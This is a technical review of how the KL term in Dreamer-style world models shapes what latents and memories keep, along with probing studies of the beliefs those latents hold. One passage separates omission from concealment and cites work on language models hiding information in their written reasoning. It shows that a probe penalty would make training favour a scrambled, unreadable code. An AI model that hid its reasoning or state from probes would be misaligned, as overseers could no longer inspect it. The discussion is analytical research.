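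More surprisingly, the sampled guess scores 0.211 bits worse than the clue under a filtering encoder, even though it is an explicit statement about the hidden fact. If the tenant, now 90% sure, chooses "gone" or "not gone" by a random draw weighted 90 to 10, writes the result on a note, and forgets about the carton, the note will be right only 82% of the time. It contains 0.320 bits of information about the milk, compared with 0.531 for the carton.

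A note reading "90% likely to be gone" would lose nothing. If the latent records the carton, the memory can compute the 90% from it and store that number instead, with the same total loss of 1.469 bits. The loss therefore penalises replacing a belief with a single random draw from it, not storing the belief explicitly. The RSSM is exposed to this problem because Hafner and colleagues designed it so that observations reach the memory only through samples.

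The extra 0.211 bits have two sources. About 0.098 bits come from a worse model of the world. Its prior has to allow for wrong guesses, so the model treats the milk as changing between the two steps 18% of the time, although it never changes. This is the same kind of error as in Becker and Neumann's thought experiment, where a hamster turns into a cat. The other 0.113 bits are the ELBO's shortfall, the divergence between the encoder and the true posterior.

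Some of that shortfall arises because 90% isn't the best-scoring answer. With the prior and decoder fixed, the best filtering encoder assigns 97% probability to the value that matches the clue. The shortfall is then about 0.04 bits, which is this model's conditioning gap. If the prior and decoder adapt to the new encoder, the total falls from 1.680 to 1.545 bits. Another round raises the encoder's probability to 99.3% and lowers the total to 1.486 bits. In the limit, the total is 1.469 bits and the sample always matches the clue, so the latent records the carton instead of guessing about the milk.

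This change would make a probe trained to read the state of the milk from the latent more accurate, because the carton matches the milk on 90% of mornings, whereas the sampled guess matched it on 82%. But the latent shouldn't be treated as the model's belief about the milk. It records what the carton indicates, even on the 10% of mornings when the carton is misleading.

For a clue of accuracy $r$, the filtering penalty is $H\big(r^2 + (1-r)^2\big) - H(r)$. It is zero if the clue is perfect or worthless. A perfect clue falls under one of the harmless cases Bayer and colleagues identify, in which the current observation determines the latent.

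The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that the loss requires the model to reproduce the clue. If the loss covered only $u$, the total loss would be 1 bit if the model dropped the clue and 1.469 bits if it kept it, so the best-scoring model would omit a clue that might be very useful to an agent.

### Whether trained networks keep useful clues

The table describes the best model, which gradient descent may not find. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a trained predictor keeps information that matters only later. They generated sequences from small random processes with known hidden states, and trained transformers to predict the next symbol. For every input, they computed the belief state given by Bayes' rule, then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to it.

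One of the paper's processes repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network that kept only the information it needed for the next symbol could drop the first bit, but then it couldn't predict the third. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next symbol.

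The trained transformer represented these belief states differently. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-symbol predictions accounted for 31%. In a simpler process, the linear map worked on held-out inputs but failed when Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

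For the process with the third bit, a linear map from the last layer alone did not recover the belief states, but one from the combined activations of all layers did. A researcher who had probed only the last layer would have concluded that the network had discarded the information. These transformers had no sampled latent and no KL term, so the experiment supports the general claim that training a network to predict makes it keep useful information, but it doesn't test the RSSM.

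### What a coordinate with zero KL can hold

Both the memory and a coordinate of the latent can hold a belief about the milk while the KL term is near zero. In a version of the example with one more step, the tenant looks at the closed fridge door after seeing the clue and before opening the fridge, and one coordinate of the latent represents the milk. At that step, on a morning with a carton, the coordinate's prior and posterior both give 90% to "gone", so its KL divergence is zero. The coordinate still holds a calibrated belief, because the milk is gone on nine out of ten mornings when it gives 90%. A KL divergence of zero means only that the model learned nothing about the milk from the latest observation.

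The coordinate also leaves the total loss for the sequence at 1.469 bits, because the memory still has the clue for the next step. A sampled guess adds 0.211 bits only if it replaces the clue. But including such a coordinate doesn't lower the loss. A coordinate that gave 50% every morning would also have a KL of zero and the same total loss. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the coordinate's prior changes with the history.

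This differs from the usual reading of a KL term near zero. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) describes such a value as a common sign that the latent conveys nothing useful about the data. That is correct for an autoencoder with a fixed prior, by the identity that Hoffman and Johnson published. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) proves the same identity for a prior that depends on the current state. With that prior, a KL term of zero shows only that the latent adds no information beyond the current state.

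Other work treats the divergence as a measure of change. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) interprets it as the number of nats missing from the prior. Psychologists and roboticists use a similar quantity called Bayesian surprise, the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing new data. *Novelty or Surprise?* attributes it to Itti and Baldi. An observer whose surprise is zero may still have strong beliefs that the data confirmed. The derivation in *NavMorph* (2025), a world model for robots that follow spoken or written directions, includes future steps without observations. In those steps the posterior equals the prior, so the KL is zero, but the model still makes predictions.

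A KL of zero does sometimes indicate a fault. Holeček and Lisý treat an average KL at a chance event that is below the event's entropy as a sign of posterior collapse. The corresponding moment in the kitchen example is step 1, where a KL of zero for the whole latent would mean that the clue never entered the model.

Parts of a latent can also stay empty permanently. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a network that learns to compress visual puzzles. When the KL of important parts of its latent fell to zero during training, those parts never recovered. The paper suggests that the rest of the network stops learning to use a part that carries no information, so training no longer pushes information back into it. Forcing the KL to stay above a minimum did not restore these parts.

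A positive KL is also inconclusive, because it shows that the latent takes in some information but not what the model does with it. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) reports a KL that settled above zero and treats this as confirmation that the latent captures several possible futures. A second experiment is better evidence that the model uses the latent, because changing the latent partway through a prediction changed the phase of the predicted movement.

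### Omission, implicit storage and concealment

People could say that several of these models "hide" the milk, but they would mean different things. A model *omits* a fact if its state contains no information about it, like the model that carries nothing to step 2. It leaves a fact *implicit* if its state contains the information, but in a form that a simple probe can't read, as with the scrambled code. The autoencoder that Chen and colleagues trained omitted some colour information from its latent, though the system as a whole retained it.

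A model *conceals* a fact only if it stores the fact in a form that is hard to read, and training or the model selected that form because it is hard to read. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an essay on language models that write out their reasoning, likewise distinguishes encoding information where people can't see it from actively "hiding" it.

The ELBO can't reward concealment in this sense, because none of its terms depends on whether anyone can read the state. The loss would need another term to favour a scrambled clue. Suppose a developer added a penalty of 0.1 bits whenever a probe read the clue. The loss would then be 1.569 bits for the plain code and 1.469 bits for the scrambled code. Training would favour scrambling because of the added penalty, with the KL term unchanged.

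Pressures other than the KL term can also make a model hard to read. Rosas and colleagues identify one, which is the attempt to make a world model as small as possible. A model that can use negative numbers in place of probabilities can sometimes have fewer states than ordinary probabilities allow. It still predicts correctly, but nobody can sample a sequence of its internal states, and it is much harder to interpret.

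Published descriptions of the KL term say that it leads a model to leave information out, as in Zhu and colleagues and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), or to rely on earlier images, as in *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (2021). *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the broader point that a world model's state must keep some information and discard other information, depending on the model's purpose. None of these papers describes the KL term as rewarding a model for disguising a fact it has kept.

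## How Dreamer changes the KL term, and what the changes do to the latent

The worked example used the plain ELBO, in which the KL term counts once and at full weight. No Dreamer agent trains on exactly that loss. At each step, DreamerV3 minimises

$$-\ln p(o_t, r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;+\; w_{\text{prior}} \max\!\big(1,\, \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p)\big) \;+\; w_{\text{post}} \max\!\big(1,\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p))\big),$$

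where $q$ is the posterior and $p$ the prior. (It also predicts whether the episode continues.) The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", leaves a quantity's value alone but makes training treat it as a constant. The first copy of the KL therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, and the second moves the posterior towards the prior. Using separate weights for the two is KL balancing. The $\max$ is the free-bits floor: while the divergence is below 1 nat, neither copy produces a gradient.

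The weights have changed from version to version, and even between drafts of the DreamerV3 paper.

| Version | Weight training the prior | Weight restraining the posterior | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, continuous control | 1 | 1 | 3 nats |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | 0.8 | 0.2 | None |
| DreamerV2, Atari | 0.08 | 0.02 | None |
| DreamerV3, first draft | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 nat |
| DreamerV3, later version | 1 | 0.1 | 1 nat |

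For DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues give an overall KL scale (1 for control, 0.1 for Atari) and a split of 0.8 to 0.2. The table lists the products of the two. The Dreamer versions scale their prediction losses differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

### A single weight

The oldest of these changes multiplies the whole KL term by one number, $\beta$. This is a smaller departure from the ELBO than it looks. If the decoder treats each pixel as a Gaussian with variance one, the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ doesn't move its minimum:

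$$\tfrac12\|o_t-\hat o_t\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \;\;\propto\;\; \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\|o_t-\hat o_t\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}(q\|p).$$

Up to a constant, the right side is the plain negative ELBO of a model whose decoder has variance $\beta$. The reward loss scales in the same way. A weight of 0.1 amounts to assuming that images contain less noise, so small errors in reconstructing them matter more.

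Different environments need different KL weights. Hafner and colleagues explain in the DreamerV3 paper that complex 3D scenes contain details that are unnecessary for control, so they need a stronger penalty than 2D games, where the background often stays still and individual pixels can matter. Lowering a single weight also lets more detail into the latent while weakening the training of the prior relative to the other losses, and a designer may want to control these two effects separately.

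### Categorical latents

DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian latent with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. A sample is a list of 1,024 zeros and ones, with a single one for each variable, and can carry up to $32 \ln 32$ nats (about 111). Sampling a class is not differentiable, so the agent uses *straight-through* gradients. The forward pass uses the sampled class, and the backward pass treats the sample as the vector of class probabilities.

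One possible advantage of categorical latents follows from the identity that splits the average KL into information and mismatch. Suppose a ball is about to appear on the left or the right with equal probability, so learning the side gives $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, of information. Let a Gaussian posterior have standard deviation 1 and a mean of −10 or +10, depending on the side. The best Gaussian prior has mean 0 and variance 101, which gives an average KL of $\tfrac12 \ln 101$, or 2.31 nats. The extra 1.61 nats are mismatch, because this prior puts much of its probability between the two posteriors, where the latent almost never falls. A categorical prior can give each side half its probability, which makes the average KL 0.693 nats, with no mismatch.

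In DreamerV2, categorical latents scored higher than Gaussian ones on 42 of the 55 Atari games and lower on 8, with the rest within 5%. In a post about DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues explain that a categorical predictor can match several separate possibilities for the next image, while a Gaussian one can't. In the paper, they treat this explanation as one hypothesis among several.

A categorical prior is also restricted, because it treats the 32 variables as independent given the memory. If two variables both record whether a lamp is on, and the memory leaves on and off equally likely, the prior can do no better than 50% for each variable. The KL is then $2\ln 2$, twice the information in the lamp's state, so the KL term favours an encoder that records the lamp once. Hafner and colleagues rely on this effect to keep an independent prior, which is fast to sample. Where that prior cannot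 express the latent's distribution, the copy of the KL term that restrains the posterior makes the latent more predictable.

This qualifies the earlier result that relabelling the latent leaves the KL term unchanged. Reordering the classes within one variable still doesn't change it, but a code that mixes several variables can raise it, because a prior that treats the variables as independent may no longer be able to represent their joint distribution.

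After seeing occasional spikes in the KL loss, Hafner and colleagues also made every categorical distribution in DreamerV3 a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution. With 32 classes, each class then has a probability of at least about 0.03%, so neither the prior nor the posterior can assign complete certainty to one class, and the KL of a single variable can't exceed about 8 nats.

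### Why the two weights differ

Pulling the posterior towards a prior that has not yet learned to predict the latent would remove information only because the prior is undertrained. Hafner and colleagues introduced KL balancing in DreamerV2 to avoid this, and used it in place of free bits. DreamerV2 scored higher on 44 Atari games and lower on 6 with KL balancing than with the ordinary KL term.

For a fixed encoder and memory, the best prior is the averaged posterior, whatever the weight on the first copy. A larger weight mainly helps the prior reach that average before the posterior changes.

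Once the prior has adjusted to the posterior, the second weight alone sets the penalty on new information in the latent. In DreamerV3 that penalty is 0.1 nats per nat of information when the floor is not active. Under the plain ELBO, the lamp that is randomly on or off has to cover at least six pixels to be worth recording. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for recording it is 0.069 nats, and one pixel is enough. DreamerV2's penalty on Atari was lower, at 0.02 nats per nat.

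The filter view therefore describes DreamerV3 less well than it describes the plain ELBO. Such a light penalty is consistent with what Freed and colleagues found on the robot-arm tasks, where the background scenery still largely organised DreamerV3's latents.

Hafner and colleagues reported in the first draft of the DreamerV3 paper that KL balancing substantially sped up learning. In the later version, they removed one technique at a time on 14 tasks and found that the KL objective contributed most to performance, ahead of the methods for normalising returns and predicting rewards. Both experiments measured scores, so they don't show which facts the latent gained or lost.

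### Which loss reaches which part

Stop-gradients block fewer paths than they might seem to. The table traces the gradient from one time step.

| Part of the loss at step $t$ | Prior network | Encoder's output at step $t$ | Memory, and through it the encoder at earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| KL copy that trains the prior | Yes | No | Yes, because the prior's input is $h_t$ |
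| KL copy that restrains the posterior | No | Yes | Yes, because the encoder's input includes $h_t$ |

In the first KL copy, the stop-gradient blocks gradients only through the current posterior. Gradients still flow back through the memory to earlier latents, so a surprise at step $t$ can train the model to record a fact earlier and keep it. DreamerV3 gives this training signal a weight of 1 and the penalty for recording the fact a weight of 0.1.

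In the kitchen example, suppose the carton in the bin is too small for reconstruction to reward recording it, but the contents of the open fridge are large enough to enter the latent. Under the plain ELBO, recording the carton adds 0.693 nats to the loss and remembering it saves only 0.368, so the best encoder leaves it out. Under DreamerV3's weights, with the floor inactive at both steps, the encoder's penalty for recording the carton falls to 0.069 nats, while the gradient from the prior still reflects the full saving of 0.368. Training now favours recording the carton, so KL balancing weakens the filtering effect of the KL term and leaves its tracking effect almost intact.

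It also means that the total loss no longer shows what training favours. In Holeček and Lisý's example, a latent omits one of 101 equally likely outcomes. Recording the outcome raises the value of the loss by 5.08 nats, because both copies of the KL count. But only the second copy restrains the encoder at that step, with a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 101$, or 0.46 nats, while ignoring the outcome can add as much as 0.94 nats. Their proof about the lowest possible loss can therefore overstate how much a trained encoder leaves out. But their poker results show that a light penalty doesn't guarantee that the latent keeps everything useful, and that removing the penalty makes the prior worse.

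### The one-nat floor

Hafner and colleagues brought free bits back in DreamerV3 to prevent a degenerate solution, in which the latent is easy to predict because it contains too little information about the input. Once the KL is below 1 nat, free bits stop training from reducing it further, so training concentrates on reconstruction and reward. In their first draft, they report that this threshold prevented overfitting in simple environments.

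The floor applies to the whole latent at each step, so the first nat of new information in every frame goes unpenalized. If nothing else in the frame is surprising, the latent can record the carton without penalty. Over 50 steps, up to 50 nats can enter the latent this way.

The same floor can remove the reward for remembering the clue. When the tenant opens the fridge, a model that has lost the clue has a KL of one bit, or 0.693 nats, which is below the floor of 1 nat. A model that kept the clue has a KL of 0.105 nats on nine mornings out of ten and 2.303 nats on the tenth. The floor raises 0.693 and 0.105 to 1 but leaves 2.303 unchanged. The table shows the average loss from the copy of the KL term that trains the prior, for different amounts of unrelated surprise in the frame.

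| Unrelated surprise in the frame | Clue forgotten | Clue remembered | Saving from remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1.000 | 1.130 | −0.130 |
| 0.5 nats | 1.193 | 1.180 | 0.013 |
| 1 nat | 1.693 | 1.325 | 0.368 |

In a frame with no other surprise, the accurate belief has a higher loss than no belief. Any prior between 37% and 63% keeps the KL below 1 nat whatever is in the fridge, so training doesn't change it. If the prior for no milk starts at 90%, the only gradient comes from the one morning in ten when there is milk, and it lowers the prior to 63%. Without the floor, training on the other nine mornings would push it back to 90%.

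This makes it harder to read the prior as the model's belief. If the prior is near 50% in a quiet frame, the memory might not contain the clue, or it might contain the clue but training never pushed the prior to use it.

Once the rest of the frame adds about 0.9 nats of surprise, every case is above 1 nat, so the floor has no effect and the full saving of 0.368 nats returns. Opening a real fridge would reveal much more than the milk, so the problem is more likely in a grid world or a card game, where a single symbol changes. The floor also matters less for facts with many possible values. If one of eight equally likely objects is behind a door, forgetting which one adds 2.08 nats to the KL, and the floor cancels only 1 nat of that.

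Other parts of the loss can also train the model to remember the clue. If the reward depends on the milk while the door is still closed, the reward head needs the clue to predict it, and the floor does not affect the gradient from that prediction.

How often real frames fall below the floor depends on the environment. In an ablation for the first DreamerV3 draft, Hafner and colleagues adjusted the KL weight to hold the average KL near 3.5 nats, and this also performed well. With that average, many frames would be above the floor. But there could still be long stretches below it, and those may be when the model has to retain a fact that the current frame doesn't show.

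### A larger latent

Dreamer's KL weights were tuned on latents of a particular size and may not suit other sizes. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) doubles the latent to 64 variables of 32 classes for a robot that follows written instructions. Its world model uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network. The encoder receives only the current images, and the decoder receives only the latent, so any fact the current images don't show has to be in the transformer's memory.

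Early in training, the posterior became almost deterministic. Each variable put nearly all its probability on one class, and much of the larger latent went unused. Kotb and colleagues call this collapse, but it doesn't look like the usual posterior collapse, in which the latent is noise. A variable that picks the same class for every image carries no information, while one that picks a different class with certainty for each kind of image carries as much as it can. The information in a variable is

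$$I(z_t; o_t \mid h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\bar q)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[H(q)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\bar q$ is the averaged posterior. A low $H(q)$ is harmful only if $H(\bar q)$ is low too.

Kotb and colleagues blame the KL weights. The KL is a sum over variables, so with twice as many variables the same weights penalise the posterior more heavily. This explanation is most plausible at the start of training, when the prior is wrong about every variable. Later, an extra variable adds to the KL only the information it holds and any remaining error in the prior.

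They raised both weights over the first 250,000 steps, from 0.1 to 0.5 for the copy that restrains the posterior and from 1 to 2 for the copy that trains the prior. They also added a bonus for entropy in the posterior. The weights start at DreamerV3's values and only increase, so they never penalise the posterior less than DreamerV3 does. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that DreamerV3's weights were too strong, and the entropy bonus may account for much of the effect. By the formula above, the bonus can't add information directly, but it could stop variables from settling on one class before the encoder has learned to use them.

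Kotb and colleagues tested the result on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out chains of five instructions. In their ablation, the larger latent with both changes completed an average of 2.44 instructions per chain, compared with 2.02 for the standard 32-variable latent with fixed weights and no entropy bonus. They point out that this tests the larger latent and both changes together. It shows that the larger latent worked with the new training, but not which change prevented the collapse.

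### Models without a decoder or without a KL term

The KL term does not by itself give the latent anything worth predicting, so the rest of the loss has to. In DreamerV3, the reconstruction loss mostly does this. Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from shaping the latent, and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients.

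Some recent models keep both the decoder and the older, unbalanced KL term. In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) trained an RSSM with categorical latents on about six hours of robot play, using a single KL term with one weight $\beta$. They then froze the model and improved the robot's skills entirely inside it. Without balancing, $\beta$ scales both the penalty on information in the latent and the training of the prior.

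R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer drop the decoder but keep the recurrent memory, the prior and the posterior. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares both with DreamerV3. R2-Dreamer trains a linear projection of the current latent state to match the encoder's summary of the current image. NE-Dreamer uses a transformer to predict the summary of the next image from past latents and actions. To prevent the trivial solution in which all summaries are identical, both use redundancy reduction, which makes paired features agree while discouraging different features from repeating each other.

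If the hidden carton helps to predict what the next image will show, NE-Dreamer's prediction loss rewards recording it, and that loss has no one-nat floor. But the transformer can attend to the latent from when the carton was visible, so the recurrent memory may not need to store that information. A probe of the memory alone could then miss it.

Keller and colleagues trained agents with 24 kinds of intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploring rather than completing a task. They then measured how well each world model supported new tasks. DreamerV3 generally did better than the two models without a decoder, both on control from body sensors and on Craftax, a survival game played from images. There were exceptions, such as R2-Dreamer's strong transfer between walking tasks when the agent received body sensors instead of images. The three models also differ in their extra networks and loss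 scales, so Keller and colleagues present the results as a comparison of strategies rather than an isolated test of the loss.

Other models replace the KL term with a squared error. TD-MPC2, a planning agent without a decoder, uses the loss that Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, give as

$$\big\| d(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}\big(e(o_{t+1})\big) \big\|^2,$$

where $e$ is the encoder and $d$ predicts the next latent. For two Gaussians with the same fixed variance, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means. This loss is therefore close to the KL copy that trains the prior, with the other copy removed. It places no direct charge on new information. It also trains the predictor towards an average of the possible outcomes.

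In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) let the gradient flow into both sides of the squared error. Mapping every image to the same point would then reduce the error to zero, so they added a second network trained to predict the agent's action from two consecutive latents. They tested the model on images of moving dots. When one dot moved at random, outside the agent's control, the number of significant dimensions in the latent still matched only what the agent could control. They count this as an advantage because it filters out distractions. It is a risk for hidden facts, because a fact such as the flatmate drinking the milk can matter to an agent that has no influence over it.

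Dreamer 4 has no KL term between a prior and a posterior either.

The term has meanwhile appeared in a family of models that used to do without it. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of its input and predicts an encoded version of the hidden part from the visible part. Earlier versions make a single prediction. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, add a random latent $z$, so that the model can represent several possibilities. Writing $s_x$ for the encoded visible part of an image and $s_y$ for the encoded hidden part, their loss is

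$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\|\mathrm{sg}(s_y) - g(s_x, z)\|^2\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s_x, s_y)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_x)\big).$$

The prior receives only the visible part, while the posterior also receives the hidden part. The KL term limits what $z$ reveals about the hidden part. Without that limit, the predictor could copy the answer from $z$. The KL term does not stop the encoders from mapping every image to the same point. To prevent that, Giakoumoglou and colleagues compute $s_y$ with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as earlier JEPAs do.

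Their model learned slightly better image features than the version with a single prediction, and its uncertainty was higher where its errors were larger. Its prior has to represent what might be in a region it never receives, much as a Dreamer agent's prior would have to represent what might be in a closed fridge. But the model works on single images, with no memory or actions, so its prior never has to keep a fact after the evidence is out of view.

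## What probes find in observed and imagined states

A Dreamer agent must remember facts after the evidence is out of view, and probes can measure how well it does so. Most of these measurements use observed states, for which the model has received every image so far. Fewer use imagined states, and those results are harder to interpret.

### What to compare a probe's score with

A probe of the tenant's memory of the bin can identify whether the milk is gone with at most 90% accuracy, because the bin is misleading on the other 10% of mornings. Guessing gives 50%. An accuracy of 85% would therefore mean that the memory had kept most of the information the bin provided. If the tenant had just looked inside the fridge, 85% would be a poor result.

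Researchers can also train a probe to predict the correct belief instead of the fact. Most experiments probe for facts because a simulator supplies them, while computing the correct belief is practical only in small environments.

Probe results also need to be compared with results from untrained networks, because a recurrent network with random weights still mixes each input into its state, so some trace of the past survives without any learning. Kuo, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained agents on small tasks with known belief states, such as choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. They fitted networks to map an agent's recurrent state to the correct belief. On the slot machines, this mapping already worked well for untrained agents, so they also fitted the reverse mapping,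 from the belief to the recurrent state. The reverse mapping fails if the state contains much more than the belief, such as a record of the whole history.

### Maps of places out of view

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, moved a camera through randomly generated cities of coloured blocks. Their model's memory was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, rather than an RSSM. The LSTM received first-person images and actions, and a second network used its state to predict later images. They trained a separate decoder to draw the city from above using only the LSTM's state, without letting that training change the LSTM. Buildings appeared on the decoded map when they first came into view and stayed there after they left it.

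Map quality depended on how far ahead the model had to predict. One version, trained to predict only one step ahead, had a map error of about 160. The best version, which predicted up to 12 steps ahead, had an error of about 117. These two versions also differed in their type of loss and memory, but predicting further ahead improved the maps for every loss tested, up to a point.

In principle, predicting one step ahead is enough, because chaining these predictions gives the probability of any longer future. But Gregor and colleagues point out that the last few frames almost determine the next one. The loss hardly changes if the model drops the rest of the map, so the gradient for keeping it in memory is close to zero.

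That is a problem for the tracking view, because the RSSM's KL term also applies only to one-step predictions. Hafner and colleagues found that a multi-step loss did not improve the RSSM's scores in PlaNet, but PlaNet's tasks require little long-term memory.

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, tested an RSSM on facts that last longer. They trained it on recordings from random mazes, froze it, and trained probes to predict the wall layout and the positions of coloured objects. They scored the probes only on the second half of each 1,000-step recording, after the camera had had time to explore. A probe on the RSSM's recurrent state predicted 94% of the wall layout correctly, compared with 84.1% for a baseline without memory. Perfect memory would give 100%, so the RSSM achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

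A linear probe was too weak to read the code for the walls, so Pasukonis and colleagues used one with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They also gave the probe the agent's position and direction, because the wall map uses fixed coordinates that the agent cannot know. A probe this large might work out the map from a raw record of past images, but they present evidence in an appendix that it did not.

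They also trained DreamerV2 agents to find the objects repeatedly. Dreamer normally starts every training sequence with an empty memory. In one variant, they carried the memory over from the previous sequence, and in another, they also added the loss for predicting object positions to the agent's training. The table shows the average number of objects found per episode.

| Player | 9×9 maze | 11×11 maze | 13×13 maze | 15×15 maze |
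|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, memory carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, memory carried over and position loss added | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

In the three larger mazes, the agent scored considerably higher when it was trained to predict object positions directly. The model had room for the positions and the policy could use them, so under the ordinary loss the memory must have either lacked them or stored them in a form that was hard to use. Object positions determine what the agent will see and where the rewards are, which gives the model an incentive to track these hidden facts, but in these mazes the incentive wasn't strong enough.

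### Beliefs without a KL term

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, compared the memories of recurrent networks with the correct beliefs. The networks learned to estimate the future reward of each action and had no world model. The researchers computed the correct beliefs with Bayes' rule in simple mazes, and approximated them with a large set of sampled positions in a hiking task with continuous positions.

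They then estimated the mutual information between the memory $h$ and the belief $b$. A second network $T$ gives a score to each pair of a memory and a belief, and training raises the right-hand side of

$$I(h; b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[T(h,b)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(h,b)}\big].$$

Matched pairs come from the same history, and shuffled pairs combine a memory with a belief from an unrelated one. If the memory contains no information about the belief, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, and no scoring network $T$ can push the bound above zero. This method doesn't assume a linear code, though it can miss a code that $T$ fails to learn.

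During training, the memory gained information about the variables that mattered for the task and lost information about those that didn't. Networks that reached higher mutual information also tended to earn more reward. This fits the distinction between useful and idle facts, and shows that neither effect requires a KL term between a prior and a posterior. A network can learn to keep useful facts because they help it predict rewards, and to drop idle ones because keeping them doesn't reduce its loss.

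### Velocity, energy and past surprise in DreamerV3

Recent work on DreamerV3 mostly probes for facts that a few neighbouring frames reveal. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained DreamerV3 and two other models on three simple control tasks, four times each. They froze the models and trained small nonlinear probes to predict positions and velocities from the latent states, with the same probes trained on shuffled answers as a control. The probes' errors were mostly 0–7% of the control's for positions and 3–22% for velocities. On the cart-pole task, DreamerV3's velocity error was 9.5% when the model learned from images and 2.3% when it received the simulator's state, which includes the velocities. So the latent states hold velocity, but less accurately than they could.

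In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained three DreamerV3 world models on video of a frictionless pendulum and looked in each model's memory for the pendulum's energy, which depends on its velocity. Without using physical labels, Bao searched for a quantity that stayed constant within a recording but differed between recordings. The quantities Bao found had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy.

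That number would be weak evidence of learning on its own. In six untrained models, the same search found quantities with correlations between 0.17 and 0.91, and four of the six exceeded 0.7. Bao's other control is more convincing. In three models trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy, and so has no such constant, the search found only correlations below 0.1.

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) probed a small DreamerV3 for its own recent surprise rather than for a feature of the environment. The linear probe used only the memory, a vector of 256 numbers, to predict whether the KL term at that step was above its median. On the cart-and-pole task, a decaying count of recent high-KL steps explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, while the current KL explained 52%. So the memory recorded past as well as present surprise. The count explained 86% on a pendulum task but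 only 26% on a task with a two-jointed arm.

The direction this probe read was at an angle of 88 degrees to the 50 directions in which the memory varied most, compared with about 64 degrees for a random direction. Looking only at the largest patterns of variation would have missed it. The large angle may partly reflect how linear probes work, because a pattern that varies little needs a large weight to affect the output.

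Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the model predicts. In *Reading the Room*, removing the probe's direction from the memory changed the probe's output far more than removing any of 50 random directions, which is almost guaranteed because the probe reads that direction. But the removal did not clearly change the error of the next prediction in any of five training runs. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shifted the internal states of two other kinds of world model along directions found by probes, and the models' predictions changed correspondingly. Those probes read visible features of Atari games, such as the ball's position, so the results don't show how a model uses hidden facts.

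### An obstacle signal that weakens in imagination

Good probe scores on observed states don't show whether the model can predict from those states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with an artificial model whose latent was the true state of the cart and pole. As they added noise to its predictions, its task reward fell, but the probes still scored perfectly.

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* directly compares observed and imagined states in simulated driving. Its RSSM, trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving, has a memory of 256 numbers and a Gaussian latent of 64. A small network takes the memory and latent as input and predicts whether there is an obstacle. The test used 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. The network was applied first to the observed state when the car met the obstacle, and then to states imagined from there using the planner's actions.

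| State | AUC | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Imagined, 1 step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Imagined, 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Imagined, 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Imagined, 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sequence with an obstacle scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the difference between the two groups' average scores, a difference that fell by 57%.

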